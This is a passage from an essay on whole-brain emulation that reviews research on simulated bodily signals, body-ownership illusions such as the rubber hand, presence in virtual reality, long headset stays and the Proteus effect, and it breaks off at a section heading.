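The table lists what a simple model might contain. The right-hand column is partly guesswork, because nobody has cleanly removed these signals from a healthy adult.

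| Signal | A simple model | What might follow if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep pressure | A level that rises while the person is awake and falls during sleep | No tiredness, and perhaps no normal sleep |
| Daily rhythm | Regular daylight, with daily changes in temperature and hormones | Sleep at drifting hours and unstable energy |
| Hunger | Glucose and appetite hormones that change with meals | Indifference to food and less structure to the day |
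| Thyroid, sex and stress hormones | The original person's usual levels, with their normal ups and downs | Low mood, loss of desire or a weak response to danger |
| Pain | A signal that rises with force or heat, up to a limit | Less caution, with little effect on general motivation |

Sleep pressure would be the most tempting signal to remove, since a worker who never tires can work all night. Sandberg mentions adenosine, a chemical that builds up and makes people feel tired. But removing the feeling of tiredness is different from removing the need for sleep. Caffeine blocks adenosine's effect, but people who rely on it still suffer from lost sleep. If an accurate brain model needed sleep to maintain its synapses and memories, an emulated person without adenosine might get steadily worse at their job while feeling wide awake.

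The daily rhythm depends on a clock in the brain, which the brain model should already contain. Light keeps that clock on time, so the environment simulator would have to provide a day and night of the right length in the emulated person's own time. If someone ran at 100 times normal speed under a simulated sun that followed the real one, each cycle of day and night would last 100 days for them.

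Hunger involves the hormones ghrelin and leptin, glucose levels and the state of the stomach. An emulated person wouldn't starve without hunger, but they might lose the reliable daily pleasure of satisfying it. Small changes in blood glucose could also affect their thinking, because raising it tends to improve memory. Sandberg suspects that life would feel different with glucose and oxygen always at their best levels. Gizmodo also cites the neuroscientist John Cryan, who suspects that gut microbes influence the brain and behaviour. The microbes' effects would be much harder to model, because researchers would first have to find out which ones matter.

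A fault in the hormones would probably damage mood the most, as McKenzie's example of thyroid failure suggests. Stress hormones need to respond to events as well as to the time of day. Sandberg similarly says that leaving out a nervous person's fluttering stomach would change how it feels to be scared.

The case for leaving out most pain is stronger, since a simulated body needn't suffer lasting injury. KS, who has had no bodily sensation since birth, earned two degrees, so ambition evidently doesn't depend on bodily pain. But she never had bodily pain to lose, and an adult who loses it may be more likely to change in character than in motivation. Young and colleagues cite a study in which people who were better at sensing their own heartbeat judged other people's pain to be worse and felt more compassion for them. This is only a correlation, and it concerns heartbeats, but it is a reason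 to check whether an emulated person who can no longer feel pain still cares as much about the pain of others.

Sandberg guesses that newly emulated people will spend an "inordinate time" fine-tuning their bodies. Someone who could turn down their own hunger, fatigue and fear might be happier, but their friends would struggle to tell whether a change in temperament was a software fault or a setting the person had chosen. To tell the difference, researchers would need a record of the original person's hormone levels, sleep and appetite, taken over months while they were alive, and a log of every adjustment made since.

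## Can a virtual body feel like one's own?

An emulated person would wake up in an unfamiliar body, even if its heart and lungs worked well. Ian Waterman still feels that his body is his own, though he can't feel it move. Since 1998 psychologists have studied roughly the reverse case, in which healthy people come to feel that a rubber hand, a mannequin or a computer-drawn figure belongs to them. The effect needs little equipment and often begins in less than a minute. Researchers still dispute how much of it comes from the senses and how much from suggestion.

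### The rubber hand

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported the original rubber hand illusion in 1998. Ten volunteers each rested their left arm on a table, hidden behind a screen, and looked at a life-sized rubber arm. An experimenter stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two paintbrushes, matching the timing as closely as possible. After ten minutes, the volunteers said they had seemed to feel the brush they could see, as if the rubber hand had sensed it. Eight called the rubber hand their own when describing the experience in their own words.

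In a second experiment, volunteers closed their eyes after the stroking and slid their right index finger along the underside of the table until it seemed level with their left one. Those who had felt matching strokes missed by an average of 23 millimetres towards the rubber hand. Those whose strokes had been slightly out of time missed by an average of 13 millimetres away from it. The first group reported the illusion for 42% of the session and the second for 7%. Psychologists call the shift in felt position proprioceptive drift and value it because it doesn't depend on a questionnaire.

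According to *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, the rubber hand illusion usually begins after 10 to 12 seconds of stroking. But Aspell, Lenggenhager and Blanke note in *Multisensory Perception and Bodily Self-Consciousness* that the felt position of the real hand drifts only a small part of the way toward the rubber one, and that the change in ownership is usually weak even after 30 minutes. Someone who agrees that a rubber hand felt like theirs is probably describing something much fainter than the ordinary feeling of having a hand.

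### From one hand to a whole body

In 2007 two teams extended the method to the whole body, using a headset that showed people a live view of themselves from behind. In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager (2007) had an experimenter stroke participants' backs while they watched the strokes land on a body two metres in front of them. When the seen and felt strokes matched, participants reported a stronger sense that the body in front was theirs. The experimenters then blindfolded them and led them away. When asked to walk back to where they had been standing, participants stopped too far forward. In *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, Pomés and Slater (2013) add that the illusion also worked with a mannequin but failed with a wooden block.

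Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, used nearly the same view but stroked the chest with one rod, out of participants' sight, while moving a second rod just below the cameras. People felt that they were sitting behind their own body, and one compared it to looking at "some kind of dummy". When a hammer swung at the empty space below the cameras, participants sweated more after matched strokes than after mismatched ones, and rated their anxiety higher, at an average of 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6.

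Aspell and colleagues discuss a proposal by Meyer that people locate themselves mainly where they see the touch happen. This would explain why Lenggenhager's participants felt drawn forward to the body they saw, while Ehrsson's felt that they had moved back to the cameras. A later experiment supports the proposal. People lay face down below a camera, and strokes on the back made them feel lower, nearer the body they saw, while strokes on the chest made them feel higher.

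It is doubtful that people truly feel a body they see from outside is their own. Pomés and Slater repeated the back-stroking experiment with 30 men and a virtual figure. Matching strokes made the men feel the touch on the figure, but their ratings of ownership were middling whether or not the strokes matched. Critics of the original study think its participants recognised themselves, as people do in a mirror, without feeling that they were inside the body in front of them.

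An emulated person would normally see through the simulated body's eyes. Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, came closer to this by fixing cameras to a mannequin's head, so that people who looked down saw a plastic abdomen in place of their own. After two minutes of being stroked in time with the mannequin, 32 participants reported on average that its body felt like theirs. In a separate group of ten, participants sweated more when a knife slid across the mannequin than when a spoon did, and the knife had less effect if the strokes had been out of time. In another experiment, the experimenter wore the cameras, and 20 people seeing through them shook the experimenter's hand while facing their own body. When the two squeezed hands in time, participants reacted more strongly to a knife near the experimenter's wrist than to one near their own.

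These results are striking, but the groups were small. Petkova and Ehrsson also left out people who rarely reacted to the threats, so the sweating data can't show how common the illusion is.

In *First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality*, Slater, Spanlang and colleagues (2010) replaced the mannequin with a fully virtual body and varied viewpoint, touch and head movement separately. Twenty-four men saw a room either through the eyes of a seated girl or from a point beside her, while a virtual woman stroked her shoulder. Later their viewpoint rose to the ceiling, and they saw the woman slap the girl. Men who had earlier looked through the girl's eyes rated her body more strongly as their own, and their hearts slowed more at the slap, which Slater and colleagues interpret as a sign of aversion. Matching touch affected the ratings less, and matching head movement hardly affected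 them. Because each combination of conditions included only three men, the experiment provides much better evidence about viewpoint than about how the three factors work together.

### What makes a body feel owned

Kilteni, Groten and Slater (2012), in *The Sense of embodiment in virtual reality*, divide the experience of having a body into ownership, agency and self-location (the feeling of being inside a body at a particular place). *The sense of embodiment in Virtual Reality and its assessment methods* reports that virtual-reality researchers widely accept this scheme. The three can occur separately. For example, Ehrsson's participants felt located at a spot where they could see no body. If engineers gave an emulated person a generic spinal cord, that person might feel for months that their simulated body was their own and that they were inside it, while having almost no agency over it.

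Viewpoint seems to matter most for feeling that a virtual body is one's own. Maselli and Slater (2013), in *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion*, tested 54 people, nine in each of six conditions, and found that they had to see the body from a first-person viewpoint to feel ownership. If the body also had realistic skin and lay exactly where their real body was, they felt ownership without touch that matched what they saw, and even when the picture didn't follow their head movements. When the body looked like plastic or was in the wrong place, ownership depended on those other cues.

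In the stronger illusions, people also stopped experiencing mismatches as wrong. Their vests vibrated at random moments, yet when they saw a virtual ball bounce on the virtual chest, they could still feel it touching them. The same effect would make badly timed simulated touch easier for an emulated person to tolerate, but it would also make them a poor judge of whether the timing needed repair.

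Other conditions are less strict than they first appear:

- **Human shape.** *Those are Your Legs* found that a human-like appearance, a first-person view and matching touch each added to the ownership of virtual legs. Petkova and Ehrsson got no illusion with a green box. But Armel and Ramachandran produced a version in which people reacted to a threat to a table, and Hohwy and Paton (2010), in *Explaining Away the Body*, found that people who already felt touch on a fake arm could go on to feel it on an object that wasn't a hand.
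- **Posture and distance.** The rubber hand has to point roughly the same way as the hidden one, and large gaps between them break the illusion.
- **Delay.** A gap of more than 300 milliseconds between the seen and felt strokes breaks the illusion, and shorter gaps can weaken it.

A virtual body therefore needs faster software to move normally than to feel like one's own. A simulated arm could feel like the person's own and still react too slowly to catch a slipping cup.

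### One source or two

Most researchers explain these conditions by how the brain combines its senses. When someone sees a brushstroke and feels one, a single event might have caused both, or the two might be unrelated. As Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025), in *The curious transference of sensations in the 'mismatched-palm' rubber hand illusion*, describe it, people interpret correlated sights and touches as parts of one event, and so experience the hand they see as the hand that feels. The causal-inference account puts this in terms of probability, using Bayes' rule:

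P(one source | delay) = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂)

Before the stroke, the probability of a single source is p, which depends on things like the hand's shape and position. L₁ is how likely the measured delay is if there is one source, and L₂ is how likely it is if there are two.

Suppose that p is 0.3 for a realistic rubber hand. If one event caused both sensations, the measured delay should be near zero, with timing errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. That makes L₁ about 0.004 per millisecond for a delay of zero. If the strokes were unrelated and each came once a second, every delay up to half a second either way would be equally likely, so L₂ would be 0.001. The probability of one source is then

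0.3 × 0.004 / (0.3 × 0.004 + 0.7 × 0.001) = 0.0012 / 0.0019 ≈ 0.63.

One well-timed stroke raises it from 30% to 63%. The table repeats the calculation for longer delays and for a blurred view that doubles the timing errors. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Delay between seen and felt stroke | Clear view | Blurred view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | 63% | 46% |
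| 150 milliseconds | 36% | 39% |
| 300 milliseconds | 2% | 22% |

A delay of 300 milliseconds between seeing and feeling a touch practically rules out a common source when the view is clear, but not when it is blurred, because the delay might then be a timing error. Chancel, Ehrsson and Ma tested this idea in 2022 by adding visual noise to the rubber hand illusion and varying the delay. People reported the illusion more often when the picture was noisy, and a model that included the noise predicted their answers better than one that ignored it.

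Taken literally, the formula treats every stroke as new evidence, so a minute of matching strokes should overcome almost any initial doubt and make people feel that even a green box is part of their body. To avoid this awkward prediction, either successive strokes must add much less evidence than the formula implies, or the brain must treat some objects as practically impossible body parts from the start. Armel and Ramachandran's experiment with a table makes the second explanation harder to accept. The account explains the effect of timing well, but it is much less constrained on shape, because a modeller can choose whatever p fits the result.

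### The dispute over suggestion

People can easily guess what they are supposed to feel when they watch a rubber hand being stroked. In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues at the University of Sussex tested 353 people on the rubber hand illusion and on a scale of hypnotisability, which measures how readily people have the experiences a hypnotist suggests. More hypnotisable people reported stronger illusions. Lush also found that people who had only learned about the procedure expected matching strokes on the real and rubber hands to produce a stronger illusion than mismatched ones.

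The finding about expectations is more damaging. Researchers usually use mismatched strokes as the control, assuming that they give participants the same hints as matching ones. If participants can guess which condition is supposed to produce the illusion, their guess might explain the difference between the two. The Sussex studies examined proprioceptive drift as well as what people say, according to NeuroBanter's post *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020). Lush thinks some people can unknowingly produce a real experience to fit what a situation seems to demand, and he doesn't accuse participants of lying.

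In 2022, Slater and Ehrsson reanalysed the data from the 353 participants and found that matching strokes produced a stronger illusion and more drift than mismatched ones at every level of hypnotisability. The timing of the strokes had two to three times as much influence as the other factors, while people's stated expectations had very little. In a separate reply, Ehrsson and colleagues argued that hypnotisable people also agree more with control statements, which describe things the illusion shouldn't cause. That would mean hypnotisable people tend to give higher ratings in general, not specifically for ownership.

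In the interview *Bodily boundaries and beyond* (Lenggenhager, Ho and Millière, 2020), Lenggenhager accepts that suggestibility may explain part of the variation between people, which is much larger than for ordinary visual illusions. But she doubts that it explains everything, partly because researchers have found similar effects in animals. She also acknowledges that many of the physiological findings have been repeated by only a few teams, and that threat responses often don't match questionnaire answers. In Slater's experiment, for example, viewpoint affected the men's heart rates but not how much they sweated.

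Other results fit both readings. *A predictive nature for tactile awareness?* describes an experiment in which people experienced the illusion even when objects approached the rubber hand without touching it. It also reports that about 30% of people feel touch when a fake hand lies very close to their hidden one. A supporter of the sensory account would say the brain predicts touch from sight, while a sceptic would say people feel what they expect to feel.

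The evidence that timing and viewpoint contribute to ownership holds up fairly well against this criticism, but estimates of how many people feel the illusion, and how strongly, are much less reliable. Suggestion might produce symptoms in an emulated person, but it might also help them feel at home in a simulated body. If they said on the first day that the body felt like theirs, that would be weak evidence that it would still feel that way a month later.

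### Tails, third arms and invisible bodies

People can accept bodies that differ a good deal from their own. Petkova and Ehrsson's male mannequin worked as well for women as for men. Kilteni's group stretched a virtual arm to three times its normal length, and participants still tended to feel that it was theirs. Guterstam, Abdulkarim and Ehrsson stroked participants with a brush while the headset showed a second brush moving through empty air, and many came to feel that they had an invisible body. A wooden block fails where empty air works, because a block in the place of a torso is evidence that no torso is there. An engineer with an unfinished body model might do better to leave the missing parts invisible than to fill them in with crude shapes.

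Changing the size of people's bodies changes how they see their surroundings. In *Being Barbie*, participants took on the body of a doll and bodies 80 centimetres, 180 centimetres and 4 metres tall. In the doll's body, an ordinary pencil looked enormous. Most people felt that they were in a giant world and didn't notice that the doll was tiny. If the body simulator got someone's proportions wrong, they might report that the furniture was the wrong size, and engineers would look for the fault in the environment simulator.

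People can also feel that extra body parts are their own, especially when they can control them. Steptoe, Steed and Slater gave 32 people an avatar with a tail, which followed their hips for half of them and moved at random for the rest. Those who could control the tail felt more ownership and agency, and quickly learned to use it in a game. Won, Bailenson and Lanier found that people with a third virtual arm learned to hit more targets than people with two arms. Researchers in Lausanne showed people two virtual bodies at once, and people identified more with both when the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt.

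Longer practice adds to this. In 2021 Kieliba and colleagues had people wear a toe-controlled robotic extra thumb over five days. By the end they could use it blindfolded or while doing sums, and it felt more like part of their body. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the individual fingers of that hand had become less distinct from one another. If an emulated person spent years with an unusual body, it might feel entirely natural, but their brain might also become less suited to their original body.

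### A body with no rival

Most of these sessions last minutes rather than five days, and signals from the participant's real body compete with the illusion throughout. *I am where I believe my body is* notes that when a rubber hand lies beside the real one, people who adopt it often feel that their real hand no longer belongs to them. An emulated person would have no hidden real hand to produce competing signals. The body simulator would generate sight, touch and proprioception from a single model, so the signals would normally agree in time and place. The causal-inference account implies that the person should then easily feel that the virtual body is their own. Their brain would still expect limbs of the original length, but the results with arms three times the normal length suggest that it could tolerate a moderate error.

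The rubber hand illusion might not work in an emulation without touch. The person watching the rubber hand feels a real brush on their own skin, and the illusion only changes where the touch seems to be. If the simulator left out touch, the emulated person would have no sensation to attribute to the visible body.

In 2017, Pozeg and colleagues came close to testing whether removing contradictory signals from the real body is enough to make a virtual one feel like one's own. They stroked the backs of 20 people with paraplegia and 20 healthy people, who saw matching strokes on a pair of virtual legs. The paraplegic patients had little or no signal from their real legs to contradict the illusion, yet they felt less ownership of the virtual legs than the healthy participants did, and those injured longest felt the least. The patients responded normally to an illusion involving the whole body.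 The leg result is evidence that removing the contradictory signals isn't enough, but it isn't decisive, because the patients had also spent years living with legs that didn't respond.

Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, argues on philosophical grounds that an emulated mind would have a body of some kind in any case. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who thought phantom limbs persist because people remain engaged in a world that calls for those limbs, Heft concludes that a virtual world would produce a whole "phantom body". Heft may be right about the bare feeling of having a body, and KS's lifelong sense of her own body, without any feeling in it, supports this. But phantom limbs are often painful or stuck in one position, so a phantom body might be miserable to have. Heft also sets aside the emulated person's memories of their former body, which would matter a great deal in practice.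 The decline that Pozeg and colleagues found over the years since injury is a reason to have touch and proprioception working throughout the simulated body before the person first wakes up in it.

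## How realistic must a virtual place be to feel real?

Since the early 1990s, virtual-reality researchers have studied what makes people feel they are inside a computer-generated place, and have found that people can react strongly even to crude scenes. But most of their experiments lasted minutes, whereas an emulated person might live in a simulated place for years.

### Being there and believing it

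Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, argued that people respond realistically to virtual events when they feel both that they are in the virtual place and that what happens there is really happening. Slater calls the first feeling place illusion, also known as presence, and the second plausibility. People can have both feelings while knowing that they are wearing a headset.

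Slater's group updated the theory in 2022 in *A Separate Reality*. They think presence comes from the ordinary link between moving and perceiving. If someone turns their head, the view should swing round, and if they crouch, they should see under the table. When every movement has the effect it would have in reality, the brain's simplest conclusion is that the person is in the place they see. Plausibility depends on other things:

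- The surroundings respond to what the person does.
- Some events concern the person directly, as when a stranger smiles at them for no obvious reason.
- If the scene imitates real life, events fit what the person knows about such situations.

The feeling of being in a place and the feeling that events are really happening can each occur without the other. Someone can feel that they are in a room but find the people in it unconvincing because nobody reacts to them. Someone on a video call can accept that the conversation is really happening without feeling that they are in the other person's office.

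In one experiment, participants saw a scene with the best available lighting, field of view, display and virtual body. They then started again with poor settings and chose which to improve until the original feeling came back. Participants trying to recover the feeling of being there chose different improvements from those trying to recover the feeling that events were really happening.

Plausibility doesn't require realism. In a virtual treatment for fear of heights, a whale swam between tall buildings and people accepted it without comment. But when Slater's group staged a fight about football in a virtual bar, some participants objected that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decor. Another bar scene, in which a fire broke out, had the best graphics the group had ever used but got some of its lowest presence ratings. The group blamed a single character who kept repeating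 the same movements.

Virtual characters seem more plausible when they show small signs of attention to the participant. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes this effect in experiments with a string quartet whose members occasionally glanced at the participant and a group of refugees on a beach who returned the participant's looks.

A plausible scene can also be unpleasant. In a pilot study of a virtual rock concert, about half of the 20 participants thought the audience was behaving in threatening ways, though nobody had programmed it to. Some women thought men were staring at them and feared harassment. An emulated person could find a place entirely believable and still hate being there.

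### The case for putting congruence first

*Congruence and Plausibility, not Presence?!* (Latoschik and Wienrich, 2021) reverses part of this scheme. It starts from congruence, the match between the information a person receives and what they expect. Congruence can hold or fail at three levels: raw sensation, perception of space and movement, and understanding of the situation. In this model, the brain weighs these matches together to produce plausibility, which then gives rise to presence, body ownership and the sense of having company.

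Latoschik and Wienrich suggest that a compelling story or task could make sensory flaws matter less, so absorbing work might compensate for an emulation's crudely simulated room. On Slater's account, such work would probably do little to compensate, because being absorbed has little to do with presence. A bored person in a dull room, for example, still feels that they are in it.

Brübach and colleagues tested the congruence model by having 40 people handle virtual cubes that either fell normally or floated. Half had been told beforehand to expect weightlessness. This explanation did not make the floating cubes significantly more plausible, as it should have if understanding can offset perception, and 39 of the 40 people rated the normal cubes as more plausible. A second experiment, with 71 people and a richer story, gave similar results. Effects on presence were inconsistent, and in the first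 experiment the floating cubes made people feel more involved.

*A Separate Reality* objects that the questionnaire asked whether the cubes behaved as expected, which differs from feeling that something is really happening. If plausibility required things to behave as expected, no fantasy world could be plausible. Slater's group is defending its own theory, but the whale supports the objection. The group also doubts that anyone could refute a model with so many adjustable weights. This seems fair unless researchers fix the weights in advance.

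### Afraid of a line drawing

The best-known evidence that people respond to simple scenes comes from an experiment with a virtual pit. In *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments*, Meehan, Insko and colleagues (2002) had people practise carrying objects in an ordinary virtual room. A door then opened onto a second room with a 60-centimetre-wide walkway around a six-metre drop, and some participants refused to go in.

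Meehan and colleagues compared heart rate, sweating and skin temperature in the two rooms. In the experiments that recorded heart rate, it averaged about six beats per minute higher beside the pit and was higher there on about 90% of visits. Participants did similar amounts of walking and lifting in both rooms, so exertion probably doesn't explain the rise.

In one experiment, 52 people visited the pit on two days. On one day, they stood on a real wooden ledge just under four centimetres high, so their toes could feel an edge where they saw the drop. This simple addition strengthened their reactions. In another experiment, with 33 people, reactions were stronger at 30 frames per second than at 20, and stronger at 20 than at 15. The experiment also included 10 frames per second, but the published ranking omits that rate, so the pattern may not hold across the whole range.

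Phillips, Interrante and colleagues (2012), in *Correlations Between Physiological Response, Gait, Personality, and Presence in Immersive Virtual Environments*, tested the effect of visual detail. They put people in a photorealistic copy of the laboratory, a copy drawn in black lines, or a photorealistic version of a different room, and then cut away the virtual floor. Heart rate and sweating showed stress in all three rooms, and neither these reactions nor people's reported sense of presence differed significantly between the rooms.

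Detail may still matter. People slowed down and shortened their steps most in the photorealistic copy of the laboratory, and less in both the drawing of the same room and the realistic picture of another one. Caution may therefore depend on a combination of detail and familiarity. Phillips and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Slater's group, in which realistic light and shadows increased both presence and stress at a virtual precipice. That result is hard to classify because shadows that move with the person make the place more responsive as well as more detailed.

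Visual detail may matter more for judging distance than for provoking fear. People wearing headsets usually underestimate distances, but the error is much smaller when they see a photorealistic copy of the room they know they are standing in. In a line-drawn copy, they underestimate again. A sketchy world might therefore frighten an emulated person as much as a real one but still make them misjudge distances.

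### Which features count

*How immersive is enough?* (Cummings and Bailenson, 2016) combined 115 results from 83 studies and found that better technology had a medium-sized effect on presence. Tracking more of the user's movements, showing each eye its own view and widening the field of view all helped significantly more than most other improvements, including better pictures and sound.

This ranking is encouraging for emulation, because a simulated body with two working eyes would already have most of what headset makers have struggled to provide. It would have stereo vision and a full field of view, and the view would turn with the simulated head because the eyes would sit in it. Engineers would still have to calculate the new view fast enough.

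The ranking has limits. Studies of tracking can compare a view that follows the head with one that doesn't, but studies of picture quality often compare passable graphics with better ones, so picture quality might matter a great deal below the range laboratories have tried. The evidence is also largely self-reported. *A Separate Reality* cites a 2021 review of more than 1,200 papers on measuring presence, in which 86% used subjective measures and 12% combined them with objective ones.

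### When the feeling breaks

Presence can break suddenly, for example when the picture stutters, or when the user leans in and sees pixels or walks into a real wall. Mel Slater and Anthony Steed proposed in 2000 that users of a good system normally feel present, and that researchers could measure presence by counting these breaks.

*A Separate Reality* predicts that presence will return after a glitch, because the view still responds to the person's movements, but that plausibility will not. Once the person has learned, for example, that a virtual character doesn't know they are there, they lose interest and move on. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for this prediction, and how many seconds presence takes to return is unknown.

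If the prediction is right, engineers should worry less about the picture occasionally freezing than about simulated people who respond unconvincingly. An empty street would be safer than a crowd that ignores the emulated person, and a voice link to one real friend might make the place more plausible than either would.

Many breaks in presence happen because the real world intrudes. Van Gemert found that both knowing about real obstacles and colliding with them can make people feel less present in a virtual place. An emulated person would have no real obstacles to collide with, but they would also have nowhere to return to when the illusion failed. A glitch that only reminds a headset user of the laboratory could therefore be much more disturbing for an emulated person.

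### Days and weeks in a headset

The longest continuous stays tend to involve one or two people. *Hold Tight* (2024) describes an experiment by Steinicke and Bruder in which one man worked, ate, slept and entertained himself in virtual reality for 24 hours. In *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues kept two people in headsets for 12 hours, measured their sickness every hour and found mild symptoms.

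The artist Wiedemann spent 48 hours in virtual reality. The Independent's *Man spends 48 hours immersed in virtual reality in artistic experiment* reports that he had no headaches or nausea but suffered a panic attack after 25 hours. Wiedemann told Motherboard that he had two during the performance and has one every couple of years in ordinary life. Two in two days is far above that rate, but he was also performing in public and living mostly on liquid food. Sarah Jones, a British academic who spent two days in a headset, wanted to see whether she would wake up not knowing she was in a virtual world. Kelly reports that this didn't happen.

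The best controlled long study is *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen university employees did their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in a headset and another five at a physical screen of similar size and resolution. They were more frustrated and anxious in the headset. They rated their well-being there at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 at the screen, and their average sickness score was 34, compared with 9. Two other people dropped out on their first day in the headset, one with a migraine and the other with nausea and anxiety.

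During the week, eye fatigue fell faster in the headset than at the screen, and five participants said they got used to wearing it. Nine liked being cut off from distractions, while three found it "a bit scary" that they couldn't see who was nearby. Two said afterwards that they were amazed by how detailed the real world looked.

The evidence on months of use comes from people who chose to keep using a headset. *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (Biener, Winston and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten owners of Apple's Vision Pro who had used it regularly for at least six months. Four used it for five to eight hours every day. Nine said they didn't feel isolated, and most had grown used to the weight. One used the virtual landscapes a lot at first but then tired of them. These were enthusiasts who could see their real room whenever they wanted,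 and people who disliked the device had presumably stopped using it.

*Usage Matters* (Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci, 2026) surveyed 295 users of social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars. Those who visited more often and stayed longer reported more presence. By contrast, ten people who visited the virtual pit 12 times over four days reacted less after the first visit, though their reactions never disappeared. Presence ratings in the pit experiments also tended to fall with repetition. Company might keep a virtual place feeling real, whereas a single frightening room loses its novelty. But people who feel more present may go back more often for that reason, and only 1% of those surveyed used virtual reality daily.

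### The headset or the world

Much of what went wrong in these studies came from equipment that an emulated person wouldn't wear.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Would an emulated person have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sore face, stiff neck, heat | Weight and fit of the headset | No |
| Eye strain | Screens with one fixed focal distance | Not if the simulated eyes can focus normally |
| Nausea | The eyes and inner ear disagree about movement | Only if the simulators disagree |
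| Unease about unseen people nearby | A real room outside the headset | No |
| Fatigue from long hours of work | The work schedule as much as the headset | Yes, if the brain model tires normally |
| Tiring of the scenery | The simulated world | Yes |

Software contributes to discomfort too. *Validation of the Virtual Reality Neuroscience Questionnaire* (2021) found that people could spend 55 to 70 minutes in a headset without significant symptoms and stayed longer in better-rated software. But they used the better software in later sessions, when they also had more practice.

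Biener's study of a working week in virtual reality can't separate the effects of the headset from those of the virtual world, because participants experienced both at once. A third week, in which the same headset showed a live camera view of the real office, would help separate them. Any difference between that week and the virtual one would come mainly from the simulated surroundings. In 2016, the philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger called for long-term studies of the psychological effects of immersion, according to the University of Mainz's *First code of conduct for the use of virtual reality established*. *From Adaptation to Intelligence* (2025) still found few long-term evaluations of virtual reality that adapts to its user.

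### Building an adequate world

An engineer with limited computing power should use it first to make the world respond promptly and correctly when the emulated person moves, looks or touches something. The next priorities are other people who notice the emulated person, and rules that stay the same from day to day. Fine textures and exact acoustics can wait, unless the person has to judge distances or do work that depends on seeing detail.

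These priorities suit the first hours of an emulation, when the aim is to make the virtual world feel like a real place. They support Sandberg and Bostrom's view that game-quality surroundings would do for early tests. Sandberg and Bostrom also guess that a person would eventually find such a world confining, which is a separate question from whether it feels real. A prisoner can feel entirely present in a cell and be desperate to leave it. The volunteers in these studies went home after their sessions, so nobody knows how months in a responsive but sketchy world would affect a person.

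## Does a different body change how a person behaves?

Someone can feel at home in a simulated body and still behave differently because of how it looks. Psychologists use the term Proteus effect for the way people's behaviour or attitudes shift towards what they associate with their avatar's appearance. Giving an emulated person a taller or younger body might therefore change their temperament a little.

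### Attractive faces and tall bodies

Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson introduced the Proteus effect in 2007 with two experiments at Stanford University. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) describes both. In one experiment, each participant received an attractive, neutral or unattractive avatar and looked at it in a virtual mirror for about a minute. Participants then met a stranger in the virtual room who was working for the experimenters. People with attractive avatars stood closer to the stranger and revealed more about themselves than people with unattractive ones.

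The other experiment gave participants avatars that were shorter than, taller than or the same height as the stranger. The two took turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and if either refused an offer, neither got anything. People with taller avatars proposed splits that favoured themselves more, and people with shorter avatars were more willing to accept unfair offers. *Web-Based VR Experiments Powered by the Crowd* (2018) reports a study modelled on this one, in which the stranger was programmed to accept any split that left them at least $20, and to demand three quarters of the money in the fourth round.

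The stranger always saw an avatar of neutral looks and equal height, whatever the participants saw, and so couldn't have caused the differences by treating tall or attractive people better.

The samples were small, with 32 people in the attractiveness experiment and 48 in the height experiment, according to *Avatar characteristics induce users’ behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes* (Ratan, Beyea and colleagues, 2019). The paper gives correlations between avatar and behaviour of 0.40 and 0.33 respectively, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

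In a follow-up, Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009, *The proteus effect*) gave people tall or short avatars for about 15 minutes of interaction and then had them negotiate face to face. Those who had been tall in virtual reality still bargained harder. This shows that the effect can outlast a session by minutes, but the researchers didn't test whether it lasts for days. Of the 46 experiments that Ratan and colleagues combined, only five measured behaviour after people had left their avatars.

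### Three explanations

Yee and Bailenson explained their results with self-perception theory, in which people whose feelings are unclear work out their own attitudes partly by observing themselves as an outsider would. Someone who sees that they are tall would infer that they must be confident. Peña and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation called priming, in which seeing a tall body brings confidence to mind and makes people more likely to act confidently. If so, this could happen even if the body weren't their own. A third explanation is identification, in which people's ideas about an avatar become linked to their ideas about themselves as they use it. The effect should then be stronger in people who feel closer to the avatar.

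In 2009, Yee and Bailenson tested whether priming could explain an avatar's effect on behavior. Some participants moved in front of a virtual mirror that showed their avatar, while others watched a video of their avatar moving. Everyone then chose potential dating partners from photographs. People with attractive avatars chose more attractive partners than people with unattractive ones, but only if they had used the mirror, so seeing an attractive face wasn't enough to produce the effect. But the mirror also gave people control over the avatar's body, so the result is consistent with both identification with the avatar and self-perception.

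Research on walking speed also counts against simple priming. In a famous experiment, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but another team could reproduce this only when the person timing the walk expected it. In a double-blind study by Reinhard and colleagues, people given elderly avatars walked more slowly after leaving virtual reality.

Self-perception theory doesn't easily explain the results of a brainstorming experiment by Buisine and Guegan. Creative-looking avatars made people more creative, and people saw those avatars as more creative, but that perception didn't account for the improvement. Martin Coesel and colleagues note that people might unconsciously infer their own creativity from their avatar. The theory would then fit the results, but it would be very hard to test.

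The evidence that identification with an avatar explains the effect is also weak. Ratan and colleagues find support for this explanation in nine experiments, nearly all of which examined something that might bring users closer to their avatars, such as customising or controlling them. But the average correlation in those nine was 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 in the others. If identification does drive the effect, laboratory studies probably underestimate how strong it would be in an emulated person, who would have no other body to identify with.

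### How reliable is the effect?

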